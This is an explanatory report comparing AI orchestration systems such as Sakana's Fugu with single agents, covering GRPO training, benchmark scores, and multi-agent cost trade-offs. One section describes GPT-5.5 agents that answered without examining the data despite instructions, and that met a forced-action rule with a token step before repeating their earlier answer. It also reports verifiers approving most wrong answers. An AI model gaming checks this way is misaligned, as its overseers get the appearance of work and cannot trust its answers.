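| 2 | GPT-5.5 | Work out the result of the battle | None |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Combine the two attempts into one answer | Steps 1 and 2 |

Gemini's first attempt got a defense statistic wrong and GPT-5.5 misapplied one of the game's rules, but the model in the third step identified the correct parts of each attempt and reached the right answer. This workflow is a small panel with a synthesizer, designed for this one question. On a difficult geometry question, Fugu-Ultra gave the last step to GPT-5.5 instead, whereas OpenRouter's test of Fusion used the same synthesizer throughout.

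Sakana trained Fugu-Ultra by reinforcement learning, using a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each training task, the model wrote a group of G workflows and the system ran them. Workflow i earned a reward r_i of 0 if the software could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to the right answer. GRPO then compared each reward with the rest of the group:

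A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

A_i is the advantage of workflow i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If four workflows earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the successful one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages. The half point therefore matters only when a group contains unreadable workflows, which is probably most common early in training. When every workflow in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

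Training makes workflows with positive advantages more likely by maximizing this quantity:

J(θ) = E[(1/G) Σ_i min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)]

E is the average over training tasks and groups of workflows. ρ_i is the updated model's probability of writing workflow i, divided by the probability for the model that wrote it. (Sakana's formula uses the letter r for both this ratio and the reward.) The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for a small number ε, which discourages large changes to the model in a single update. GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Sakana trained without one.

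NVIDIA's Orchestrator-8B was trained with a reward that accounted for cost, but neither version of Fugu was. Fugu-Ultra got the same reward for a correct answer whether its workflow had one step or five, so the reward didn't train it to use only one worker when one was enough.

Workers in a workflow can use tools, and the system keeps their tool histories separate. A worker sees another's results only if its access list includes them. If workers shared a tool history, the first worker's approach would tend to set the direction for the rest, who would then add little. Sakana calls this problem orchestration collapse. Without any sharing, though, every worker would have to find the same files again, so Fugu-Ultra lets workers see the tool calls from earlier workflows in the same conversation, but not those from the current one.

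In one SWE-Bench Pro task, adding a second one-time-password device to an account in the Teleport project caused a validation error. Opus 4.8 followed the error through the server code and into the password library, then got stuck. GPT-5.5 started over and traced the fault to the client program, where concurrent operations interfered with one another. With that information, Opus found the right fix. Sakana chose this and the other examples in its report, so they show how the system can succeed but not how often it does.

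### The June scores

The table gives Sakana's results on three agentic benchmarks, in percent.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2 | 58.6 | 54.2 | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| τ³ Banking | 20.6 | 20.6 | 8.4 | 21.7 | 20.6 |

Fugu-Ultra led its best worker by 4.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro and by 3.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Sakana compares these gains to the improvement from one generation of models to the next. On τ³ Banking, a set of document tasks in a mock bank, Fugu-Ultra tied with two of its workers. Across the 11 benchmarks in Sakana's full table, it beat all three workers on seven, tied the best of them on one, and trailed at least one on three. The table gives no margins of error, so the smallest leads, such as 50.0 against 49.8 for Opus on Humanity's Last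 Exam, could be due to chance.

Plain Fugu beat GPT-5.5 by 2 points on Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-Bench Pro it scored 10 points below Opus 4.8, one of the models in its pool. If Opus's 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro holds in the harness that Fugu used, Fugu would have scored much higher by sending Opus every task. Fugu's score was within half a point of GPT-5.5's, which would make sense if Fugu rarely chose Opus.

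Sakana compared Fugu with its own workers and, separately, with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. Beating the workers would show that orchestration improves results. Matching the two Anthropic models would give customers a substitute for models that, according to Sakana, they could not get. Sakana used the higher of the two models' scores whenever it had both, which made the comparison harder for Fugu. It published these scores in bar charts but left both models out of its main table. It also did not define how close two scores had to be to count as level.

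Sakana also reports that Fugu surpassed both Anthropic models in scientific reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the main test in that field, both versions of Fugu scored 95.5%, which is about nine wrong answers out of 198. With so few errors left, one leading system can outscore another only slightly.

### Where the comparison scores came from

Sakana ran Fugu itself but took most of the workers' scores from elsewhere. Ideally, it would have run Fugu and its workers in the same harness, with the same limits and grader. The appendix to its technical report gives the details, including those for LiveCodeBench and LiveCodeBench Pro, which use competition programming problems, and SciCode, which uses scientific programming problems.

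| Benchmark | How Sakana tested Fugu | Source of the workers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent harness, up to 1,000 turns | The models' developers |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 harness, up to 500 turns | The developers or the public leaderboard |
| τ³ Banking | pass@4 | The tau-bench leaderboard |
| LiveCodeBench | With a repair to the grader | The testing firm Vals AI |
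| SciCode | With newer software in the grader | Artificial Analysis |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Without tools | Sakana's own runs |

Both changes to the graders were reasonable, because the original graders could reject correct programs. But Sakana did not regrade the workers' answers, so the changes could raise only Fugu's scores. If the graders at Vals AI and Artificial Analysis had the same faults, they may have marked some of the workers' correct programs as wrong.

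The τ³ Banking result is harder to interpret, because Sakana reports pass@4 for Fugu and does not say which measure the leaderboard scores used. A pass@4 of 20.6% could mean an average single-attempt score as low as about 6%, if all the tasks are equally hard for the system, or as high as 20.6%, if it solves the same tasks every time. If the leaderboard scores came from single attempts, Fugu-Ultra only tied with the workers despite having four attempts at each task to their one.

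LiveCodeBench Pro is probably the fairest comparison in the table, because Sakana ran the workers itself. Fugu-Ultra scored 90.8, GPT-5.5 scored 88.4 and plain Fugu scored 87.8. Fugu-Ultra led its best worker by 2.4 points, about half its lead on SWE-Bench Pro. However, LiveCodeBench Pro's problems are self-contained, and the models had no tools.

Sakana AI's earlier results give some idea of how much the source of a score matters. The *Sakana Fugu* beta announcement, from April 2026, includes scores for two of the same benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 appears in both sets of results, but the June set uses newer versions of Claude Opus and GPT.

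| System | LiveCodeBench, April | LiveCodeBench, June | SWE-Bench Pro, April | SWE-Bench Pro, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 93.2 | 93.2 | 54.2 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 90.3 | 88.5 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus (4.6, then 4.8) | 92.4 | 87.8 | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| GPT (5.4, then 5.5) | 92.1 | 85.3 | 51.2 | 58.6 |

On LiveCodeBench, Fugu-Ultra's lead over the best single model grew from 0.8 to 4.7 points, although its own score did not change. Gemini's score fell by 1.8 points, and the new versions of Opus and GPT scored 4.6 and 6.8 points below the ones they replaced. A change in how the tests were run is a more likely explanation than a decline in all three models' programming ability. Fugu-Ultra's unchanged score is also a little odd, since Opus 4.8 came out only in late May and the June version therefore had at least one new worker.

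Gemini's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 5.8 points between April and June, more than Fugu-Ultra's 4.5-point lead over Opus in June. Sakana tested Gemini with mini-SWE-agent in April but used Google's figure in June. It also tried to test Opus in April, but the runs often timed out, so it used Anthropic's figure, which Anthropic measured with its own harness.

These differences do not necessarily favor Fugu. If Opus 4.8 would also have scored lower in Sakana's setup, Fugu-Ultra's real lead was more than 4.5 points, and plain Fugu's shortfall was less than ten. Sakana also ran SWE-Bench Pro in a second harness and found consistent results for Fugu. But the size of the lead is uncertain without a run of Opus 4.8 under the same conditions. Much of Fugu-Ultra's 19.5-point rise since April probably came from better worker models, because the best Opus score rose by 15.8 points.

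Sakana gives no cost per task for any of these results. Its limit of 1,000 turns on SWE-Bench Pro was effectively no limit, and each worker in a Fugu-Ultra workflow could make any number of tool calls. In Deng and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, a $2 limit reversed the order of two models. The technology news site The Decoder noted at the time of the release that Sakana had not addressed how much orchestration adds to the cost.

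### Results on longer and more open-ended work

Sakana also chose several tasks to test Fugu on, and it ran the competing models on them itself under the same settings. It labeled Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as Models A, B and C, and changed which model had which label from task to task.

The longest of these tests used AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits the training code, runs it and keeps any change that lowers the error on unseen text, measured in bits per byte. Each agent ran 123 experiments over about 14 hours, and Sakana repeated the process three times per system.

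| System | Average final error (± standard deviation) | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 0.9774 ± 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 ± 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 ± 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
| Model A | 0.9822 ± 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Fugu-Ultra had the lowest average error, but its lead over Model C was only 0.0007. With three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0013, so the lead is too small to establish which system is better. Sakana concludes that Fugu-Ultra improved both peak performance and consistency. Fugu-Ultra's best run was the best overall, but Model C's results varied less. The evidence that Fugu-Ultra beat Model A is much stronger, because the gap was 0.0048.

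Fugu-Ultra led by a larger margin in a test on classical Japanese letters, where the characters are often scattered across the page. An expert marked the correct reading order on 25 pages. Each system wrote a program to predict the order and improved it over many rounds of trial and scoring. Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.642 for the best single model and 0.473 for plain Fugu. The systems apparently improved their programs on the same 25 pages used for the final scores, so the result may not carry over to other letters.

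Sakana also asked each system to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The programs from Fugu-Ultra, plain Fugu and Model A solved all 300 test cubes, with Fugu-Ultra's solutions averaging 19.72 moves and Model A's 19.76. The programs from the other two models crashed and solved none. Each system had only one attempt, so this is a small test despite the 300 cubes, and a second program from either of the failed models might have worked.

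### The case for orchestration

Sakana argues that orchestration can improve AI systems without training ever larger models, because different models are good at different things and a system can assign each one the work it does best. The June scores give this argument some support. Among the worker models, Opus 4.8 scored highest on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.5 scored highest on Terminal-Bench, but Fugu-Ultra outscored both models on both benchmarks. Even a system that only matched the best worker on each kind of task would be useful to customers who don't know in advance which model to choose.

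Sakana's other main argument is that a company that depends on one provider can lose its service overnight, and it cites export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a recent example. Fugu can send work to other models if one becomes unavailable, and Sakana expects to need about two weeks to train and test a new version of Fugu when an important model comes out. The Decoder objected that Fugu would have fewer options if several leading providers restricted access at once. The three worker models that Sakana named in June all come from American companies, so one government's rules could affect all of them.

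Customers can exclude particular models from the pool in plain Fugu, but not in Fugu-Ultra, for instance to keep data away from a certain provider. Sakana keeps the routing secret, so customers don't know which models worked on a request.

Sakana tested Fugu with nearly 500 early users before the June release and published comments from a few of them. A software engineer wrote that Fugu-Ultra found more than twenty issues in a code review where other tools found about three. A researcher finished an analysis of about 20 papers and several patents in a few hours instead of the usual three or four days. These accounts of real work are encouraging, but Sakana picked them, and they leave out details a buyer would need. For example, the engineer did not say how many of the issues were real faults, and a long list of false alarms would make a review slower.

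### Later versions and prices

Sakana has updated Fugu several times since June. In July 2026, Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reported gains of up to 7.9 points from newer workers and claimed a lead over Fable 5 in complex coding and reasoning. In August, Sakana began adding open models from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. It also offers Fugu Cyber, a version for security work.

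The current flagship is Fugu Ultra 2.0. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (September 2026) reports that it came first or tied for first on five of eight benchmarks and placed in the top two on seven. One of those five is SWEFish, an internal Sakana test based on the company's own coding work. Fugu Ultra 2.0 scored 74.3 on DeepSWE, which tests repairs in large code projects. On Chartography, a test of interpreting visual data, it scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5.

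Sakana names three models that are not in Ultra 2.0's pool (Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) but does not name the models that are. Its announcement describes the pool as open and specialized models, but also refers to frontier models that the system orchestrates. Without a list of the models in the pool, it is harder than it was in June to judge how much orchestration contributes. If one model in the pool would have scored 74 on DeepSWE by itself, for example, Ultra 2.0 could beat every model in Sakana's comparison while adding almost nothing to that model's result.

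Fugu Max, which came out at the same time, has Sakana's largest pool and is designed to get good results at a low price. Sakana compared it with other models in a similar price range on ten benchmarks. Fugu Max scored highest on six, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, and on seven, no single model in the comparison matched its combination of score and cost.

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The table lists current prices per million tokens for ordinary inputs and outputs.

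| Version | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Price of the most expensive model involved | Price of the most expensive model involved |
| Fugu from January 5, 2027 | $5 | $25 |
| Fugu Ultra 2.0 | $5 | $30 |
| Fugu Max | $2 | $6 |

The fixed prices for Fugu and Fugu Ultra rise for inputs of 272,000 tokens or more. Monthly plans cost $20, $100 or $200.

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. If Fugu Max used three times as many billed output tokens as a model priced at $12 per million, its output would cost 50% more despite its lower price. Early independent testers criticized Fugu's speed and cost, according to The Decoder. Sakana reports the tokens and cost of every request to the customer, so users can measure what their own tasks cost.

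## Teams of agents against a single agent at equal cost

One request to Fugu-Ultra can start several workers, and Sakana has not published the cost per task. Fugu-Ultra's lead over the best worker may come from organizing the work well or from doing more of it. In OpenRouter's test of Fusion, most of the gain remained when the panel was two copies of the same model, so extra work can matter a lot. To separate the two effects, researchers give a single agent the team's budget and measure how much of the team's lead remains.

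### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a team solves 75% of tasks and costs four times as much as a single agent, which solves 60% per run. For the same money, the single agent can make four runs. If it fails on the same tasks every time, four runs still solve 60%. If each run independently has a 60% chance of solving any task, and someone always picks out a successful run when there is one, four runs solve 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97.4%. The team's score is 15 points higher than the single agent's in the first case and about 22 points lower in the second.

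Most agents fall in between. Say the agent always solves 40% of the tasks, solves another 40% half the time and never solves the last 20%. One run still solves 60% on average. In four runs, it solves 40 + 40 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 77.5% of the tasks at least once. Choosing among the runs at random gives 60%, and choosing perfectly gives 77.5%. To match the team's 75%, the agent's method of choosing must gain at least 15 of those 17.5 points, or about 86%.

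For a fair comparison, the single agent needs the same budget as the team and the same way of choosing among attempts. If the team can run tests or use a verifier, the single agent should have the same tests or verifier. It also needs the same tools, because a team that can search the web would probably beat an agent that can't, even if the team divided the work badly.

Researchers also have to decide what to hold equal, such as token count or cost. A team of cheap workers may use more tokens than one expensive agent and still cost less. Even at the same price per token, equal token counts can cost different amounts, because each new worker starts without the discount for text already processed. The money for four separate runs could instead pay for one agent to revise a single answer for longer, or for a stronger model.

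### Work that divides into parts

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent at equal dollar cost on four kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the single agent and the team's orchestrator. The orchestrator could not do any of the work itself, so it created workers, gave each one a role and a task, and merged their results. For each kind of task, the single agent's spending limit was the team's average cost, and the single agent kept reasoning and revising until it reached that limit.

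| Task | Haiku 4.5 alone, ordinary budget | Team led by Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about many documents | 16.10 | 40.36 |
| Finding the cause of a software failure | 3.19 | 2.00 |
| Writing a long survey of several papers | 26.19 | 40.50 |
| Collecting facts from the web into a table | 7.01 | 19.05 |

With the team's budget, the single agent's score for survey writing rose from 26.19 to 31.25, so the extra money accounts for about 5 points of the team's 14-point lead. The team also stayed ahead at equal cost on the document questions and the web tables. It had no advantage in finding the causes of software failures, but the scores were too low to judge either system well.

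The team also had the advantage of drawing its workers from a pool of six models. One of them, GPT-5-mini, scored 33.43 on survey writing by itself with an ordinary budget, more than Haiku scored with the team's whole budget. Some of the remaining nine points may come from having a model that writes better in the pool rather than from dividing the work. This is less likely to explain the result on the document questions, where the best of the six models scored 20.10 alone, half the team's score. Gao and colleagues also chose tasks that suit teams, and their single agent revised one answer rather than choosing among several attempts.

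A broader comparison shows how much the result depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, all with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the workers never communicated and the system merged their results. In the second, all communication went through an orchestrator. In the third, workers talked to each other directly, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with direct contact between workers.

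On financial analysis, the team with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. This is a relative change, so it would raise a score of 30% to about 54%. On web browsing, a team whose workers communicated directly scored 9.2% higher than the single agent. On PlanCraft, a test of planning in a game, every kind of team scored lower than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

Financial questions often divide into parts that don't depend on each other, so one worker can look up a company's revenue while another looks up its debts. In a plan, however, each step depends on the ones before it. A worker that takes over at step six needs an exact account of the first five steps, and a summary may leave out a detail that matters. Messages between workers also use tokens that a single agent with the same budget could use on the problem itself.

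Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict performance from features such as the difficulty of coordination and the number of tools. The model explained about 37% of the variation in scores, too little to forecast how well a particular team will do. But it correctly predicted the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, so it may still help a developer decide whether to try a team.

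### Jobs too large for one context

A single agent keeps all its work in one context (the text a model can take into account at once), so it doesn't have to pass messages. But when the context fills up, the harness has to shorten or drop earlier material. A team can spread the same material over several contexts.

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect by simulation. It turned real problems in finance, data analysis and other fields into networks of 10 to 1,000 subtasks, some of which need the results of others. A language model then wrote a plan that assigned each subtask to an agent and stated which results to pass on and how much of each to keep. A program calculated the quality of the result from a few fixed rules, without any agents carrying out the plan.

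Each subtask's quality starts at the average quality of the results it builds on, and falls whenever an agent has to compress its material. If every compression removes 10% of the remaining quality, five in a row leave 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a subtask needs a result that the plan does not pass on to it, the program halves the quality of that result. The table compares single agents and teams on the same 50 networks, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

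| Context limit per agent (tokens) | Single agent | Team | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.423 | 0.725 | +0.302 |
| 32,000 | 0.649 | 0.821 | +0.172 |
| 64,000 | 0.792 | 0.852 | +0.060 |
| 128,000 | 0.852 | 0.859 | +0.007 |

The team's quality rose only modestly as the token limit grew, while the single agent's doubled because it no longer had to compress its work repeatedly. At 128,000 tokens, the single agent was ahead on networks of 10, 20 and 50 subtasks, so the team's tiny average advantage must come from the largest networks.

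To check the simulation, Ren and colleagues had six models plan real jobs in Claude Code and compared the quality of the results with the simulated scores. The correlation was 0.816, but with only six models, it ranges from 0.421 to 0.949 depending on which one is left out. Simulated time and token use did not predict the real figures. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact crossover point, and it can't show whether the team is worth its cost. SwarmBench's results fit the pattern, since the team scored two and a half times as high as Haiku alone on document questions that come with an average of more than 200,000 tokens of text.

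A single agent can also save space by keeping notes instead of its full history, which complicates the result of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They built a team from Qwen3-8B, the open model that NVIDIA's Orchestrator-8B is based on. An orchestrator assigned tasks to three specialists, for web search, code and reading files, and kept a short structured summary of progress. Żywot and colleagues compared the team with two single agents, one using a model of the same size and one using a model four times as large. Both had direct access to the tools. The scores below are percentages, with explicit reasoning switched on for the single agents and the team's orchestrator.

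| Benchmark | Single 8B agent | 8B team | Single 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue (questions that link several facts) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The team beat the single agent of its own size on all five benchmarks. It tied with the larger agent on GAIA, beat it on AIME and trailed it on the other three. The team averaged at most 11,700 tokens per question, compared with 19,500 for the single 8B agent, so a comparison at equal token use would have given the single agent fewer tokens.

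But the team had the summary as well as specialists, whereas the single agents reread their whole history at every turn. A single agent with the same kind of summary might have gained much of the same benefit. The specialists' ability seems to have mattered little. When Żywot and colleagues replaced them with models of 1.7 billion parameters, the score on GAIA stayed at 23.0. Without explicit reasoning, the team scored 12.7 on GAIA and the single 8B agent scored 15.2, so dividing the work helped there only when the orchestrator reasoned explicitly about its plan.

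### Members with different strengths

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* tests the usual argument for mixing models, that each contributes something the others lack, by holding the number of answers fixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, one answer from the strongest of six models scored 53.1. Merging answers from all six models raised the score to 59.1, but merging six answers from the strongest model with the same synthesizer raised it to 65.7.

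Wang and colleagues had found the opposite on the same benchmark, where answers from six different models did better than six answers from one model. They do not name the model that gave the repeated answers, but *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* suggests it was a weaker one. In more than 200 further experiments reported there, both the quality and the variety of the answers helped, but the best results usually came from high-quality answers with fairly little variety.

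*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* tried 13 mixtures of three small models, one general, one for mathematics and one for code, on a test of each skill. Six combined answers from the model suited to each test beat every mixture, even though specialists ought to be the best case for mixing. A single answer from the specialist also beat every mixture in mathematics (69.57, compared with 67.62 for the best mixture) and code (49.51, compared with 47.00). The weaker answers in the mixtures seem to have led the model that combined them to discard some correct ones.

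These comparisons assume someone already knows which specialist suits each test. On a combined set of all three kinds of question, two of the mixtures scored higher, but by only 0.17 and 0.35 points. The models date from 2024 and answered written questions without tools, so the result is weaker evidence about long agentic tasks.

Agents can also have different strengths because they use different tools. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on business software, including 330 tasks on the platform of their employer, ServiceNow. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, a command-line agent solved 55 tasks that a browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the command-line agent failed. Some of these differences must be due to chance, but others have clear causes. For example, the browser agent could switch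 to another user's account in two clicks, while the command-line agent never managed it.

Bechard and colleagues then gave one agent both the browser and the command line. With Sonnet 4.6, it solved 72.1% of tasks, slightly fewer than either specialist, and cost about four times as much as the command-line agent. It used the browser for 82% of its actions, even for work that the command line could do faster. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with both tools solved 83.0%, compared with 79.1% and 77.6% for the two specialists. A good enough model can therefore combine the strengths of both tools without a team, though it needs to know when to use each.

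### When one agent is already good

A planner can also help an agent that has all the tools it needs. Bechard and colleagues compared a single command-line agent with a pair of agents, a planner that worked out the steps and an executor that carried them out. Both agents in the pair used the same model and tools as the single agent. The 729 tasks came from ServiceNow, the software project host GitLab, and ERPNext, which handles business records such as orders and invoices.

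| Model | System | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single agent | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planner and executor | 74.8% | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single agent | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Planner and executor | 78.8% | $1.41 |

The planner added 2.1 points with Sonnet and almost nothing with Opus. Each Sonnet score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so even the Sonnet gain is uncertain. That gain came mostly from ERPNext, where the pair solved 74.4% of tasks and the single agent solved 67.6%. Many ERPNext tasks involve several records that depend on one another. The pair did slightly worse than the single agent on ServiceNow, and with Opus it scored about four points lower on GitLab.

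Bechard and colleagues did not match the costs, and their pair cost 24 cents more per task than the single agent. If second attempts cost no more than average, that money would let the single agent retry about 43% of the tasks, and it failed only 27%. It would have to repair just one failure in 13 to catch up with the pair, but it would first have to recognize its failures, which is the hard part, as it is for a cascade.

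On ERPNext, Bechard and colleagues also let the single agent save notes for later tasks. Its score rose 5.3 points and its cost fell from 46 to 35 cents, while the planner raised the score 6.8 points and the cost to 68 cents. The notes recorded things like unusual field names and settings that do the opposite of what their names suggest. They help only when later tasks resemble earlier ones, and the agent went through the tasks just once, in a fixed order.

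In tests by Kim and colleagues, adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent solved more than 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to gain and the coordination overhead remained. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked this rough threshold in *Same Context, Different Agents*, using 35 pairings of newer models with five benchmarks that involve finding and combining data. Where the single agent scored above 45%, a team lowered accuracy in 13 of 17 pairs, by an average of 4.7 points across the 17. At or below 45%, it raised accuracy in 17 of 18, by an average of 14 points.

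The rule can still be wrong in individual cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar average scores when working alone, 21% and 25%, but working in a team added 35 points for GPT-5.5 and less than one for Gemini.

### Whether a larger budget could replace the team

Sourati and colleagues traced this difference to how the models tend to behave. They tested seven models on 1,514 questions about files, databases, documents and web pages, running each model both as a single agent and as a team of copies of itself. In the team, a planner without tools split the question into parts, specialists searched and calculated, and a verifier accepted each result or sent it back. The table gives the average effect of switching from one agent to a team.

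| Models | Usual behavior when working alone | Change in accuracy | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Examine the data, then answer | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Often answer without looking | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | Look, but often give up | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

A single GPT-5.5 agent answered 54% of the questions without using a tool, although it was instructed to calculate answers from the data. The GPT-5.5 team made 4 to 16 times as many model calls, so its gain might have come from the larger budget alone. To test this, Sourati and colleagues ran two more versions of the single agent. In one, the harness rejected any answer until the agent had taken at least one action. In the other, it also rejected answers until the agent had made as many calls as the team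 had on the same task.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 alone | Must act first | Must also match the team's calls | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 22% | 40% | 38% | 73% |
| HybridDeepResearch | 8% | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| FDABench, multiple choice | 3% | 6% | 6% | 40% |

The extra calls closed at most 37% of the gap and did no better than requiring a single action. The agent typically took one action, then repeated an answer until the harness allowed it to stop. In 50% to 86% of runs, it repeated the answer it had given before looking at anything. On HybridDeepResearch, the agent used the web in only 5% of the forced runs, compared with 98% of runs for the team.

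The experiment matched the number of calls rather than the dollar cost, and the forced agents cost only 33% to 62% as much as the team. It is good evidence that the team structure made GPT-5.5 do work it would not do alone, but weaker evidence that a team was necessary for that work. The simplest alternative to a team is a different model. Working alone, Opus 5.5 scored 82%, 61% and 70% on the same three benchmarks, well above the GPT-5.5 team on each.

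Models that already examine the data had no such habit to correct, and the team cost more and solved fewer tasks. It lost mostly on tasks that combine a database with documents and web searches. Sourati and colleagues also cite Tran and Kiela (2026), who found that single agents did better than teams on questions that link several facts when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning.

### The cost of coordination

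As a team grows, its agents have to communicate more. Eight agents form 28 pairs and 48 form 1,128, so direct contact between every pair soon becomes impractical. An orchestrator reduces the number of connections, but it has to read every report and keep track of which agent needs what information.

That last job becomes a bottleneck in Ren and colleagues' simulations. With 100 subtasks, output quality was almost unrelated to the number of agents but rose with the share of necessary results that the plan passed along. Claude Opus 4.8 passed along 98% of them with 500 subtasks but only 44% with 1,000. Raising the maximum team size from 16 to 64 more than doubled the number of agents in use but barely changed the overall score.

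A physics experiment found a similar limit in real runs. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) compares groups of 5, 18 and 48 agents with pairs of agents that worked in isolation. After using the same number of tokens, the groups of five did at least as well as the pairs, with a score of 3.4 against 3.2 on one problem and a much larger lead on the other. The groups of 18 and 48 were behind at that budget and needed several times as many tokens to reach their best results. They did save time, which may justify the extra tokens for someone with a deadline.

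Software projects show a similar pattern. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. Total token use kept increasing, and a buyer pays for the total, so eight is not necessarily the best team size.

Mistakes also spread between agents. From the traces, Kim and colleagues found that teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 when the workers never communicated, and 4.4 when an orchestrator checked their results. Even with checking, teams amplified errors more than a single agent did.

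### Who checks the work

Adding a verifier does not guarantee a careful check. In Sourati and colleagues' teams, the verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers from the three strongest models. The teams' finished answers also sounded more certain than a single agent's, so readers had less warning that an answer might be wrong. The share of runs that expressed doubt was 35 percentage points lower for Opus 5.5 as a team than alone, and 29 points lower for Sonnet 5.5. When a question was ambiguous, the strongest models stated their assumptions in 23% of runs alone and in 8% as a team.

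GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. One question asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Astra answered correctly in four calls when working alone. In the team, the verifier rejected a table labeled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and the team reported after 41 calls that it could not determine the answer.

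## How test conditions and chance change a score

Published scores rarely come from tests as closely matched as those comparing teams with single agents. A model's score can change with its harness, its settings and the computer it runs on, and it also varies by chance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games in one harness and 99.9% on the same games in another.

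### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. They are turn-based and two-dimensional, and the agent gets no instructions, so it has to discover the controls and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline, the median for people who completed the same level.

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of the API through which programs send requests to OpenAI's models. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, although the tester can't read it. The other, compaction, summarizes a conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs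 at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
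| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. With the adapter and no reasoning, it scored 34 points higher than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. In the standard harness, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance may have played a part.

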